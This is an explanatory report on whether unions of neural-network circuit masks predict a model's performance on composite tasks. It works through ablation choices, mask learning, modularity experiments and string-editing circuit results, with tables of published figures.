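# Do unions and intersections of circuits predict a model's behaviour on composite tasks?

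## Circuits, masks and what it would mean to predict a composite task

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that reproduces the network's behaviour on one task with the rest of the network switched off. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a trained network produce which behaviour. Researchers have extracted circuits for many narrow tasks, such as finishing a sentence with the right name or reversing a string of symbols. But most tasks that people care about require several simple skills together, and there are too many combinations to extract a circuit for each. Ten skills already make 45 pairs and 120 triples. It would be useful if circuits could be combined, so that someone with one circuit for reversing a string and another for doubling its last symbol could use the two to predict how well the model will do both in a row.

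Researchers have the same hope for other task-specific pieces of a model. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a network on examples of one task. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a variant that uses fewer resources. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small addition to each chosen weight matrix, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. Both methods produce a change in weights that one can store and combine with others. Researchers usually write this change as a task vector, which is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from.

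### A network as a graph

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes text in layers. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the information at each position. These components all read from and add to a shared running total called the residual stream. One can therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever a later component reads an earlier one's output, and a circuit is a subgraph of this graph.

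In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the most studied circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences like "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The circuit contains 26 of these heads, or 1.1% of the total when each head is counted separately at each position in the sentence. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name, "Anna", to the output.

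A circuit can be written as a mask, *m*, which is a list of N zeros and ones, one for each of the N components. If *mᵢ* = 1, the circuit keeps component *i*. Researchers choose what counts as a component. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) masks single neuron activations in a model of about 58 million parameters. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues) masks edges, of which the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) masks individual weights, multiplying each one by 0 or 1. Adding two circuits makes sense only if both are masks over the same list of components in the same model.

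### What to put in the gaps

Removing a component is less simple than it sounds, because the components after it still need some number as input. The experimenter replaces the component's activation with an uninformative value, and this replacement is called ablation. Write *aᵢ(x)* for the activation of component *i* on input *x*, and *ãᵢ* for the filler. The circuit then runs with

*aᵢ* = *mᵢ* · *aᵢ(x)* + (1 − *mᵢ*) · *ãᵢ*

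so that a component inside the circuit works as usual and one outside it passes on only the filler.

Zero ablation sets the filler to 0. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset. They used mean ablation instead, which sets the filler to a component's average activation over a reference dataset. This removes only the information that varies across that dataset. For the name task, they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so the filler could still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. Bhaskar and colleagues take the filler from a slightly altered input that has a different correct answer. If each task has its own averages, the union of two circuits also depends on which task's averages one uses as filler, and therefore on the order in which one adds the circuits.

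In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied the ablation used to test the name circuit, which had recovered 87% of the full model's performance in the original test. Some reasonable-looking variants gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below zero. They traced one cause of this variation in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its edges carries nothing useful except the position of each symbol. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the edge. Swapping in an activation from another input preserves the information, because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit can leave the edge out. Both circuits are valid, because the ablation partly defines the task. Taking the union of circuits found under different kinds of ablation is therefore doubtful.

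### Faithfulness, minimality and completeness

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's output matches the full model's output on the task. Wang and colleagues measured it using the raw score for the right name minus the raw score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 for the full model and was 0.46 lower for the circuit, which gives the 87%. Mondorf and colleagues compare the circuit's and the full model's entire probability distributions over the next symbol. They report 1 minus a normalised distance between the distributions, so 1 means a perfect match.

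Any such number is an average over a particular set of prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit for the name task matches the model on average but misses it on many individual sentences. The number also depends on how the prompts are worded. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit extracted from sentences about two people scored a poor 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three. One therefore has to decide which inputs make up task A before combining its circuit with another.

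A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing irrelevant. In practice, this usually means choosing the mask with the fewest 1s among those whose circuits can perform the task.

Completeness, which asks that the circuit contain everything the model uses for the task, is the hardest of the three to meet. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of the heads that copy the name to the output, the score dropped by only 5%, because previously idle backup heads took over the copying. Their criterion therefore requires the circuit and the model to break in the same way when they lose the same parts. Formally, if *F* is the task score, *M* the model and *C* the circuit, the gap |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every subset *K* of the circuit. Checking every subset is infeasible, so they sampled. Random subsets gave small gaps, but a search for bad cases found subsets with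 a gap as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original score. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that takes less computation, which is to delete the circuit from the full model and see whether the model can still do the task. If it can, the circuit is incomplete.

Chen and colleagues also explain why circuits so often leave out part of the model's mechanism. Suppose two paths lead to the same result and either is enough, as in a logical OR. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will keep only one, since the second adds size without improving accuracy. If two different tasks both use this pair of paths, the search may keep one path for the first task and the other path for the second. The two masks then share nothing at that point, although the model uses the same machinery for both tasks.

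### Learning a mask

With N components there are 2ᴺ possible masks, far too many to try. Continuous sparsification avoids trying them all by letting the mask take values between 0 and 1 during the search. Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, devised it to shrink networks and trained the weights and the mask together. Mondorf, Wold and Plank freeze the weights, so the mask can only select from what the model already contains.

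Each component gets an adjustable number *sᵢ*, and the method replaces *mᵢ* with σ(β*sᵢ*), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Training then adjusts the *sᵢ* to minimise

(mismatch between circuit and full model) + λ · Σᵢ σ(β*sᵢ*)

The sum on the right is the size of the soft mask, and λ sets the penalty for keeping a component. β starts at 1 and grows exponentially during training, which makes the S-curve steeper. For example, a component with *sᵢ* = 0.05 has a mask value of about 0.51 at β = 1 and 0.99995 at β = 200. With *sᵢ* = −0.05, the value goes from 0.49 to 0.00005. The optimiser can easily switch a component between kept and removed while the curve is gentle, but this gets harder as the curve steepens and pushes mask values towards 0 or 1. At the end of training, every component with a positive *sᵢ* gets a 1 and the others get a 0.

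The price λ has no correct value. For the task of copying a string, Mondorf and colleagues tried several:

| λ | Faithfulness | Share of activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.228 | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.833 | 10.5% |
| 0.0001 | 0.943 | 13.3% |
| 0.00001 | 0.992 | 16.2% |
| 0.000001 | 0.999 | 29.8% |

The last step raises faithfulness by less than one point and nearly doubles the size of the circuit. On string repetition, the lowest penalty for keeping activations produced a circuit containing 65% of the model's activations. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on a search setting, and any measure of how much two circuits overlap will change with it. The objective also has no term for completeness, a gap that the same paper acknowledges.

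### Adding and comparing masks

Two circuits *A* and *B*, represented as masks over the same components, can be combined position by position. The union keeps a component if either circuit keeps it, the intersection keeps it only if both do, and the difference *A* ∖ *B* keeps it if *A* does and *B* does not.

Two ratios measure the overlap between circuits. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared components by the number in the union. Intersection over minimum (IoM) divides that number by the size of the smaller circuit, which gives the share of the smaller circuit that lies inside the larger. For example, in a network with six components, the circuits *A* = {1, 2, 3, 5} and *B* = {2, 3, 6} have the masks 111010 and 011001. They share {2, 3} and their union is {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}, so the IoU is 2/5 and the IoM is 2/3. The difference *A* ∖ *B* is {1, 5}.

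Chance alone produces overlap between big circuits, so an overlap of two thirds means less than it seems to. Two masks that each keep a random half of a network have an IoM of about 1/2 and an IoU of about 1/3. Overlap means much more when circuits are tiny. Bhaskar and colleagues extracted two circuits from CodeLlama-13B for evaluating Boolean expressions, one for prompts that give an instruction and one for prompts that give worked examples. Each kept about 0.04% of the edges. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the edges of the sparser one, whereas random masks of that size would share almost none. The intersection alone did the task well above chance.

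Differences between masks matter most for composite tasks. An atomic task is a simple task that serves as a building block, and a composite task needs two or more atomic tasks together. The matched union is the union of the circuits for exactly the atomic tasks that make up the composite one. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) also extract a circuit for the composite task and subtract the matched union from it. They call the remaining components, which appear in none of the atomic circuits, bridge nodes.

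This arithmetic treats "the circuit for a task" as one definite object. There is some support for that, since Mondorf and colleagues trained five masks for the same string operation from different random seeds and got identical results. But a repeatable procedure doesn't guarantee a unique answer, and Sheng and Fu argue that preserving a behaviour does not single out one circuit. A different extraction rule, applied to the same model and task, can return a different mask, which overlaps differently with the masks for other tasks.

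### Kinds of composite task

"Needs two skills together" covers at least three different situations.

Lepori and colleagues trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. The other three obey a conjunction, a rule that requires two conditions to hold at once, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". A network could solve this task with one detector for "inside", another for "touching" and a component that combines their outputs.

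In a chain, one operation feeds another. The string-editing data of Mondorf, Wold and Plank contain such chains. "Reverse echo A B C" means doubling the last symbol to get A B C C, then reversing the result to get C C B A. The proof tasks of Sheng and Fu nest in a similar way. To prove "(p and q) or r" from proofs of p and q, the model has to pick the left side of the "or" and build the "and" inside it.

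In a choice task, the model must decide between classes. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) takes the union of two circuits, each for a single image class, and tests whether that union can distinguish the two classes without further training.

A union of circuits can fail for a different reason on each kind of composite task. For a conjunction, it can contain both detectors but lack the part that combines them. In a chain, the reversing circuit has to work on a string that exists only as an intermediate result inside the network, not in the prompt. For a choice, the two circuits have to produce scores on a common scale so that the scores can be compared. Success on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence about the others.

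### Unseen by whom?

Papers on this subject often report success on "unseen" combinations of tasks, and the word has two meanings. It can mean that the model was never trained on the combination, or only that the researcher extracted the circuits from atomic tasks, even though the model's training included the combination.

For the string-editing experiments, Mondorf and colleagues trained their base model on around 83,000 examples that cover all ten operations and their compositions, so the model had the opportunity to learn whatever it needs to combine operations. Sheng and Fu come closer to testing combinations that a model has not seen in training, since some of their models first receive supervised training on atomic proofs alone. Those same models then go through reinforcement learning on composite proofs only, so the combinations are new to them only until that second stage.

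Both senses matter to an auditor. If the model was trained on the combination, the open question is whether atomic circuits reveal what it learned. If it was not, the model may fail, and a good forecast would have to predict that failure.

### Three claims of increasing strength

The weakest useful claim is retention, which means that the union of two circuits still performs both source tasks. Retention isn't guaranteed, even though the union contains every component of both circuits, because a circuit's behaviour also depends on which components it leaves out. If the first circuit leaves out a component that the second includes, the union restores it, and this can disrupt the first task. This disruption is called interference.

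Extension is a stronger condition, which requires the union to do a further task that neither circuit could do alone. A union is at least as large as the larger of the two circuits, and a large enough union is close to the full model, so it may do the new task only because the full model can. If a union keeps most of the network, its success on a new task is therefore very little evidence about composition.

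An audit would need forecasting, which means predicting the model's score on a composite task from its atomic circuits before anyone has extracted a circuit for the composite task itself. The prediction must also be better than one made from the wrong parts, and Sheng and Fu specify a good set of controls to test this. They compare the matched union with a mismatched union, built from atomic circuits in the same model that overlap little with the right ones, and with random sets of components that have the same size and spread over layers as the matched union. If the matched union tracks the composite score no better than these controls do, knowing the atomic circuits has not improved the prediction.

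The random baseline is an important test of a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) compared six existing circuits with random ones. The name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model, but two others were significantly more faithful only when the random circuits contained 30% of it. Removing a circuit from the full model also did not always hurt performance more than removing a random circuit of the same size. A set of components can be enough to perform a task even if the model does not depend on it, and predicting the full model's behaviour requires the components it does depend on.

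## Splitting a learned rule into two subnetworks

Before trying to join separate circuits, one can try the easier experiment of splitting a network trained on a composite rule. This involves finding the weights that handle one half of the rule and removing them. If the network then fails at both halves, its two skills are entangled, and there is little reason to expect them to combine as independent parts. If it fails only at the half whose weights were removed, it at least stores the two skills in different places.

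### Specialisation and reuse

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) ran an early version of this experiment in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* They trained a network, froze its weights, and then learned a mask over the individual weights using examples of only one subtask. They looked for specialisation, where the network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. Building blocks need both properties. A block for multiplication, for example, should only multiply, and the network should use it wherever it has to multiply.

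One test of specialisation used networks trained to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input naming the operation. With the mask for one operation applied, the networks scored 100% on that operation and at most 3% on the other. One network was feed-forward, passing information once through a stack of layers. With the addition mask applied, it tended to add even when the input specified multiplication.

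A subnetwork can perform its own task perfectly and still be impossible to remove without damaging the other task. Csordás and colleagues also inverted each mask, which keeps only the weights that the mask removes. Without its addition weights, the feed-forward network still got 69% of multiplications right. Without its multiplication weights, it got only 20% of additions right. An LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps, fell to 6% or less on both operations in both cases. The two masks shared many weights, especially in the input and output layers, so removing one operation also damaged the other. The multiplication mask was 3.8 times as large as the addition mask, which may be why removing it did more harm.

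The test for reuse had the network compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each pair. The networks learned addition separately for each pair instead of using one adder for both. The masks for the two sums barely overlapped. With every weight needed for the first pair removed, the feed-forward network still solved 94% of the second pair's sums but only 20% of the first's. The LSTM solved 100% of the second pair's sums and 2% of the first's.

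To check that the method could detect sharing, the researchers copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, so that the hidden layers processed both pairs in the same way. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. The researchers attribute the missing reuse to routing being hard to learn. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry numbers to a shared adder also transform them, and nothing in training pushes the network to separate the two operations.

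Their most relevant experiment for composite tasks uses SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which the network has to translate into "JUMP JUMP". Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on every kind of command, so both had seen "jump" combined with other words. They then learned a mask on a subset that contained "jump" only on its own, along with combinations of the other commands. These examples would be enough for a network that applies general rules to work out "jump twice". But the masked networks did much worse on combinations with "jump", because the mask had removed weights that mattered only for those combinations. In the LSTM, it removed almost half of the output-layer weights for "jump". Similarly, on school mathematics problems, networks masked using easy examples lost accuracy on hard ones governed by the same rules.

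This is a problem for adding circuits. If a network has weights that it uses only for a particular combination, the union of circuits extracted from the atomic tasks will not contain them.

### The odd-one-out experiment

In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues asked a similar question about networks trained on images and on sentences. They call a network structurally compositional if it breaks a complex task into subroutines, solves each with a modular subnetwork, and combines the results. Alternatively, a network could match each new input to a learned template for the whole rule, and it would then have no separate parts to find.

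In their four-image puzzle, the Inside-Contact rule requires one shape to be inside another and touching it. The test examples form two sets, one for each subroutine. In the first set, the odd image has shapes that touch, but neither is inside the other, so only a check for "inside" can identify it. In the second, the odd image has one shape inside another without touching it, so only a check for "contact" can identify it. Other visual rules paired one of these conditions with a condition on the number of shapes. The researchers built a similar task from sentences for BERT-Small, a small transformer language model, with rules about grammatical agreement between a subject and its verb or between a pronoun and the noun it refers to.

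Once a network has learned the whole rule, the procedure freezes its weights θ and learns a mask *m* for one subroutine, say "inside", by continuous sparsification. The mask defines two networks:

- the subnetwork, with weights θ · *m*
- the ablated model, with weights θ · (1 − *m*)

The ablated model is the result of the difference operation, full model minus subnetwork. Since the full model's mask is all ones, subtracting the subnetwork just swaps the zeros and ones in *m*. If the network is structurally compositional, the two networks should have opposite strengths:

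| | Examples that "inside" decides | Examples that "contact" decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Inside" subnetwork | better | worse |
| Full model minus that subnetwork | worse | better |

The experimenter then repeats this with a mask for "contact", and the pattern should reverse.

The bottom row is stronger evidence than the top one. Learning a mask is a kind of training, and it can produce abilities that the network did not use. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier work that got non-trivial accuracy from frozen random weights just by choosing which ones to keep. The mask search might therefore have created a subnetwork that detects "inside". The search is less likely to explain why an ablated model loses "inside" and keeps "contact", because it does not train the leftover weights to do anything.

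### How well the networks split

Lepori and colleagues analysed only networks that had learned the full rule to more than 90% accuracy. This excluded the vision transformer (ViT), which failed to learn the visual tasks. The visual results therefore come from two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and its wider-layered version, Wide ResNet50.

In both of these and in BERT-Small, the subnetworks generally did better on their own subroutine and the ablated models on the other one. But the two skills were often imperfectly separated. The degree of separation depended on the architecture and the rule, and some ablated models showed little of the predicted difference. The paper's conclusion is therefore only that networks often implement subroutines in modular subnetworks.

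In the language experiments, BERT-Small split into two subnetworks more consistently when it started from weights pretrained on unlabelled text than when it learned the task from scratch. This is mildly encouraging for larger language models, which are all pretrained, but BERT-Small is tiny next to them and the grammatical rules were simple.

As a control, the researchers also ran the mask search on networks with random weights. Even if the search finds a working "inside" detector, removing it leaves only untrained weights. If the ablated model still seemed good at "contact", that would suggest a fault in the test.

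Lepori and colleagues chose the mask-search settings that maximised the ablation effect, which favours a positive result. The leftover weights were not trained to keep the other skill, but the experimenters selected masks partly by how well those weights kept it. The results are best read as showing how cleanly a network *can* be split by a researcher who tries several masks, and a typical mask would probably split it less cleanly.

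### From splitting to joining

*Break It Down* and *Are Neural Nets Modular?* conflict less than they seem to. Both found some specialisation, which is what the odd-one-out experiment in *Break It Down* tests. The negative results in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* concern reuse and weights specific to a combination, and the odd-one-out experiment measures neither. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the two papers as mixed evidence on whether networks are modular.

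It also doesn't test how the parts are joined. Even if the masks for "inside" and "contact" separate perfectly, the weights that combine the two checks could sit in both masks or in neither, and the signature in the table could appear in either case. Testing this would require combining the two subnetworks and checking whether the pair reproduces the full model's answers.

Even that would not be a forecast, because the network learned the two conditions together as parts of one rule. A forecast requires a third task. Masks from different networks cannot be added, so the "inside" mask from a network trained on Inside-Contact cannot be combined with a "number" mask from a network trained on number and contact to predict performance on inside and number together. Each network in the experiment learned only one composite rule, so the experiment can test whether that rule splits but not whether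 its parts predict performance on a new combination.

The method is also limited because the researcher has to name the subroutines before looking for them. A network may not divide a rule where a person would, so a failed search for "inside" could mean only that the network uses some other visual cue.

### What later work confirmed and qualified

The same three researchers soon found a case of the reuse that Csordás and colleagues had missed. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, trained a small transformer on two arithmetic tasks. Both tasks need the remainder of *a* after division by 29. The first also needs a remainder of *b*, and the second a remainder of *c*. Instead of looking for weights that solve a whole subtask, circuit probing looks for weights whose output sorts the inputs by one intermediate value, such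 as the remainder of *a*. The researchers then deleted each of these circuits:

| Circuit deleted | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared value, found on task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Shared value, found on task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Value needed only for task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% |
| Value needed only for task 2 | 48% | 4.8% |

Deleting the circuit for the shared value destroyed performance on both tasks, whichever task the researchers had used to find it, so the transformer did use one computation for both. The last two rows show the expected separation, but 28.1% and 48% are poor scores for tasks that supposedly did not need the deleted part. The separation would have looked even worse if the researchers had not restricted the deletion to the only weight matrix of the attention block in which the two task-specific circuits differed.

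They also applied the method to GPT-2 small, where deleting a circuit in the sixth layer's attention block made the model worse at matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons outside the circuit did no harm. They failed to find a circuit for this agreement in the larger GPT-2 medium. They caution that circuit probing can give evidence that a model performs a computation but cannot establish that it does not. They also leave open how several circuits within one block combine into a single output, which one would need to know to add them.

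A subnetwork can also be more accurate than the model it came from. Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, trained a transformer to translate English into Japanese. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". On sentences where such a phrase described an indirect object, as in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", the full model was right 47.0% of the time. A mask learned on sentences of this new kind selected a subnetwork that scored 91.4%. When such phrases described the subject, the full model scored 0.0% and the subnetwork 57.0%.

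When Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the subnetwork's activations, they found that it relied partly on a solution that does not use grammatical structure. The subnetwork's performance therefore doesn't establish that the network had learned the general rule and that other weights were interfering with it. The gap between 47.0% and 91.4% is a bigger problem for forecasting, because anyone who judged the model by this subnetwork would badly overrate it, even though all of the subnetwork's weights come from the model.

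More recent papers question what a learned mask finds. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) warns that pruning can change a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs while leaving its validation accuracy intact. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out that earlier methods train a mask only for the case where the discarded weights are fully off. If those weights are irrelevant, switching them off halfway should also make no difference, but the paper argues that the masks would be very unlikely to pass an adversarial version of this test. It infers this from how the masks are trained, but the inference seems reasonable, because training doesn't select for masks that work under conditions it never includes.

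Masks may also miss structure. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for modules in subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activations that each mix many neurons. They often found clear separation in networks whose individual neurons showed none. In recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks, they found sharp double dissociations, where one intervention impairs the first task and spares the second, and another does the reverse. Lepori and colleagues had looked for this pattern in weights. A messy split between two masks is therefore only weak evidence that the underlying computations are not separate.

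How well a network splits also depends on how it was trained. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained small feed-forward networks on five rules at once: *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and the composite *a*(*a* + *b*). They added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and measured how concentrated each weight's influence was on particular rules. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.277 without the penalty and 0.883 with a fairly strong one. The first layer stayed comparatively mixed. A network trained without such a penalty may therefore be harder to split.

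To compute *a*(*a* + *b*) without retraining, Shi and colleagues ran the addition subnetwork on *a* and *b*, rounded each output to 0 or 1, and fed the result into the multiplication subnetwork together with the original *a*. A second arrangement computed *a*² and *ab* in parallel and passed both to the addition subnetwork. At the two strongest penalties they report for this test, both arrangements matched or beat the full network on the composite rule.

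The full network is a modest baseline, since in the worst run it got only about 78% of the individual output bits right despite being trained on *a*(*a* + *b*). More importantly, the researchers never merged the masks. They kept the subnetworks separate and manually connected the output of one to the input of the next, which worked because sums and inputs have the same seven-bit format. A union of the two masks would lack this connection, so the multiplication weights would have to take *a* + *b* from the network's hidden activations, in whatever form the addition weights had left it.

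## Unions of string-editing circuits

Mondorf and colleagues trained one transformer on ten string-editing operations and extracted a circuit for each, so all the circuits are masks over the same network. They then ran unions of these circuits as new circuits, without manually connecting one circuit's output to another's input.

### The ten operations and their circuits

The operations come from PCFG SET, a dataset that Hupkes and colleagues built in 2020 to test whether networks learn to combine rules. Each prompt contains a command word followed by one string or by two strings separated by a comma. Commands can be nested. In the table below, the first six operations edit the string A B C D, and the last four edit the pair "A B, C D". Accuracy is the share of prompts for which the entire output is correct.

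| Operation | Output | Full model's accuracy | Circuit's accuracy | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy | A B C D | 100% | 99% | 13% |
| echo | A B C D D | 100% | 93% | 15% |
| repeat | A B C D A B C D | 94% | 86% | 20% |
| reverse | D C B A | 99% | 96% | 16% |
| swap | D B C A | 100% | 94% | 16% |
| shift | B C D A | 99% | 95% | 16% |
| append | A B C D | 85% | 75% | 34% |
| prepend | C D A B | 83% | 73% | 39% |
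| remove_first | C D | 98% | 97% | 28% |
| remove_second | A B | 100% | 92% | 16% |

The 58-million-parameter network has a six-layer encoder that reads the whole prompt and a six-layer decoder that writes the answer one symbol at a time. The decoder gets information from the prompt through attention modules called cross-attention.

The masks cover the outputs of individual neurons in the attention and feed-forward modules, and each mask keeps or removes a neuron at all positions together. Mondorf and colleagues learned each mask from 16,000 prompts that used only one operation and tested it on 4,000 others. They replaced a removed neuron's activation with its average over the training prompts for that operation. Some of these prompts apply the operation more than once, as in "reverse reverse A B C", which returns A B C.

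To check whether the search finds the right neurons, the researchers wrote copy, echo, reverse and swap as short programs. They compiled these into transformers with Tracr, which turns a program into network weights, so they knew in advance which neurons performed each task. The search recovered all of these neurons for copy, reverse and swap. The compiled echo model got only 42% of its answers right, and its circuit reproduced that behaviour too.

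This is a good test of whether the search discards idle neurons. But each compiled model performs only one operation, on strings of four symbols, so the test can't show whether the search correctly separates ten operations that share one network, which matters more for unions.

### What the sizes and overlaps mean

Append, prepend and remove_first have the largest circuits. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that more complex operations use more of the network, but a difference in search settings could also account for much of the size difference. The penalty λ for keeping an activation was ten times smaller for all four two-string operations than for the six others. When the researchers lowered the penalty for repeat by the same factor, its circuit grew from 20% of activations to 32%, close to the 34% for append.

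Most pairs of circuits have an IoU between 0.20 and 0.30. Reverse, swap and shift overlap more, at 0.36 to 0.42, and append and prepend reach 0.46. Two random masks that each keep 16% of the activations would have an IoU of about 0.09, so the 0.42 for reverse and swap is well above chance. Append and prepend have larger circuits, and random masks of their size would have an IoU of about 0.22.

These chance figures are probably too low because the circuits are not spread evenly over the network. The copy circuit keeps 17% to 42% of the activations in each cross-attention module but almost none in most of the decoder's other modules. The other one-string circuits look broadly similar. Random masks with the same distribution over modules would overlap more than masks scattered over the whole network.

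Each of the other nine circuits contains only about half of the copy circuit, with reported IoM values from 0.42 to 0.57, although Mondorf and colleagues describe it as largely embedded in them. The overlap figures are also approximate. For repeat and reverse, Mondorf and colleagues report an IoM of 0.39, which would limit the IoU of two whole masks to about 0.24, but they report an IoU of 0.27. They may have averaged the ratios over parts of the network.

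Similar circuits can also do poorly on each other's tasks. Among the one-string operations, the reverse and swap circuits overlap the most, yet the reverse circuit gets 1% of swap prompts right and the swap circuit gets 27% of reverse prompts right. The swap circuit may get some of those reverse prompts right just by swapping, since the two operations give the same answer for strings of two or three symbols.

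### One circuit on another circuit's task

A union's score has to be compared with the scores of its source circuits on the same prompts. On copy prompts, the repeat circuit scores 90%, the echo circuit 83% and the swap circuit 65%. The copy circuit scores 0% on echo and repeat prompts and 16% on swap prompts, even though repeating a string amounts to copying it twice.

The one-string circuits look more versatile when they are scored by faithfulness instead of on whole answers. The copy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.64 on swap prompts, because copying and swapping produce the same symbols in the middle of the string. Its faithfulness is 0.01 on the positions where the two correct answers differ, so it mostly still copies when the prompt asks for a swap.

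The prepend circuit is the most versatile of the circuits for two-string operations. It gets 88% of remove_second prompts right, 64% of append prompts and 41% of remove_first prompts. It is also the largest of these circuits, so it has the best chance of containing the neurons that other operations need. The remove_first circuit gets 55% on remove_second, while the remove_second circuit gets 0% on remove_first. The researchers suggest that remove_second may need little more than copying up to the comma and stopping.

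A circuit may fail on another task even if it has the editing skill. The reverse circuit gets 0% on copy prompts, but its own training prompts include double reversals, for which the right answer is the original string. It is 96% accurate on data like its training prompts, so it can presumably output an unchanged string when the command is "reverse reverse". It may fail on copy prompts because it lacks the neurons that recognise the word "copy".

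### What happened when the circuits were combined

Mondorf and colleagues report five unions, all of one-string circuits, and test each on all six one-string operations. In the table below, the number in brackets is the score of the better of the two source circuits alone, and bold marks the two tasks the union's circuits came from.

| Union | copy | echo | repeat | reverse | swap | shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
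| repeat ∪ reverse | 80% (90) | 78% (6) | **69% (86)** | **10% (96)** | 4% (21) | 0% (1) |
| swap ∪ reverse | 57% (65) | 2% (0) | 0% (0) | **45% (96)** | **60% (94)** | 33% (7) |
| swap ∪ repeat | 89% (90) | 13% (6) | **0% (86)** | 56% (27) | **84% (94)** | 31% (7) |
| shift ∪ echo | 94% (83) | **46% (93)** | 0% (0) | 1% (1) | 2% (8) | **56% (95)** |
| reverse ∪ echo | 54% (83) | **6% (93)** | 0% (0) | **80% (96)** | 27% (8) | 15% (0) |

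The paper's text gives 31% for reverse ∪ echo on swap, but its figure shows 27%, which this report uses. The 31% may have been copied by mistake from the result for swap ∪ repeat on shift, which is also 31%.

The union beats the better of its two source circuits by more than ten percentage points in seven of the 20 cases that pair a union with a task neither circuit came from. The most striking gain is on echo, where the repeat circuit gets 6% of prompts right, the reverse circuit gets none, and their union gets 78%. The union of swap and reverse gets 33% on shift, where the swap circuit alone gets 7%.

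The losses are larger and more consistent. Each of the ten bold scores is lower than the score of the circuit extracted for the same task. Reverse falls from 96% to 45% in the union with swap and to 10% in the union with repeat. Repeat falls from 86% to 0% in the union with swap.

Mondorf and colleagues write that, on tasks at least one source circuit can do, a union's score is generally a blend of the two circuits' scores. Many of the results fit this description, such as the union that scores 80% on copy when its source circuits score 90% and 0%. An exception is repeat ∪ reverse, which scores 10% on reverse, lower than both of its source circuits (96% and 12%).

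### Why the order matters

Repeat ∪ reverse is not the same circuit as reverse ∪ repeat. Both keep the same neurons, but they fill the gaps differently. For a union *A* ∪ *B*, neuron *i* has the value

- *aᵢ(x)*, its normal activation, if *A* or *B* contains it
- *ãᵢᴬ*, its average activation over the prompts for task *A*, if neither contains it

With zero ablation the order would not matter, since every task has the same filler.

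The averages may carry information about the command, because averaging over thousands of "repeat" prompts keeps whatever those prompts have in common. In a union that starts with the repeat circuit, thousands of removed neurons would then constantly signal "repeat", even when the prompt's command is "reverse".

The published scores fit this suspicion. The next table shows how many percentage points each source task's score drops from the score of its own circuit.

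| Union *A* ∪ *B* | Loss on task *A* | Loss on task *B* |
|---|---|---|
| repeat ∪ reverse | 17 | 86 |
| swap ∪ reverse | 34 | 51 |
| swap ∪ repeat | 10 | 86 |
| shift ∪ echo | 39 | 47 |
| reverse ∪ echo | 16 | 87 |

Task *B* loses more than task *A* in all five unions, by an average of 71 points against 23. For task *A*, the only change from circuit *A* to the union is that the neurons found only in *B* now work normally. For task *B*, the neurons found only in *A* now work normally, and the averages that fill the gaps also change. Reverse appears as both task *A* and task *B*. It loses 16 points when its own averages fill the gaps and 51 or 86 when another task's averages do, although its partner is different each time.

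This is only suggestive, because the paper reports each pair in just one order. Running the same five unions in the opposite order would need no new masks and would show how much of the loss comes from the filler. Until someone does that, the 0% for repeat under swap ∪ repeat is not good evidence that swap neurons disrupt repeating.

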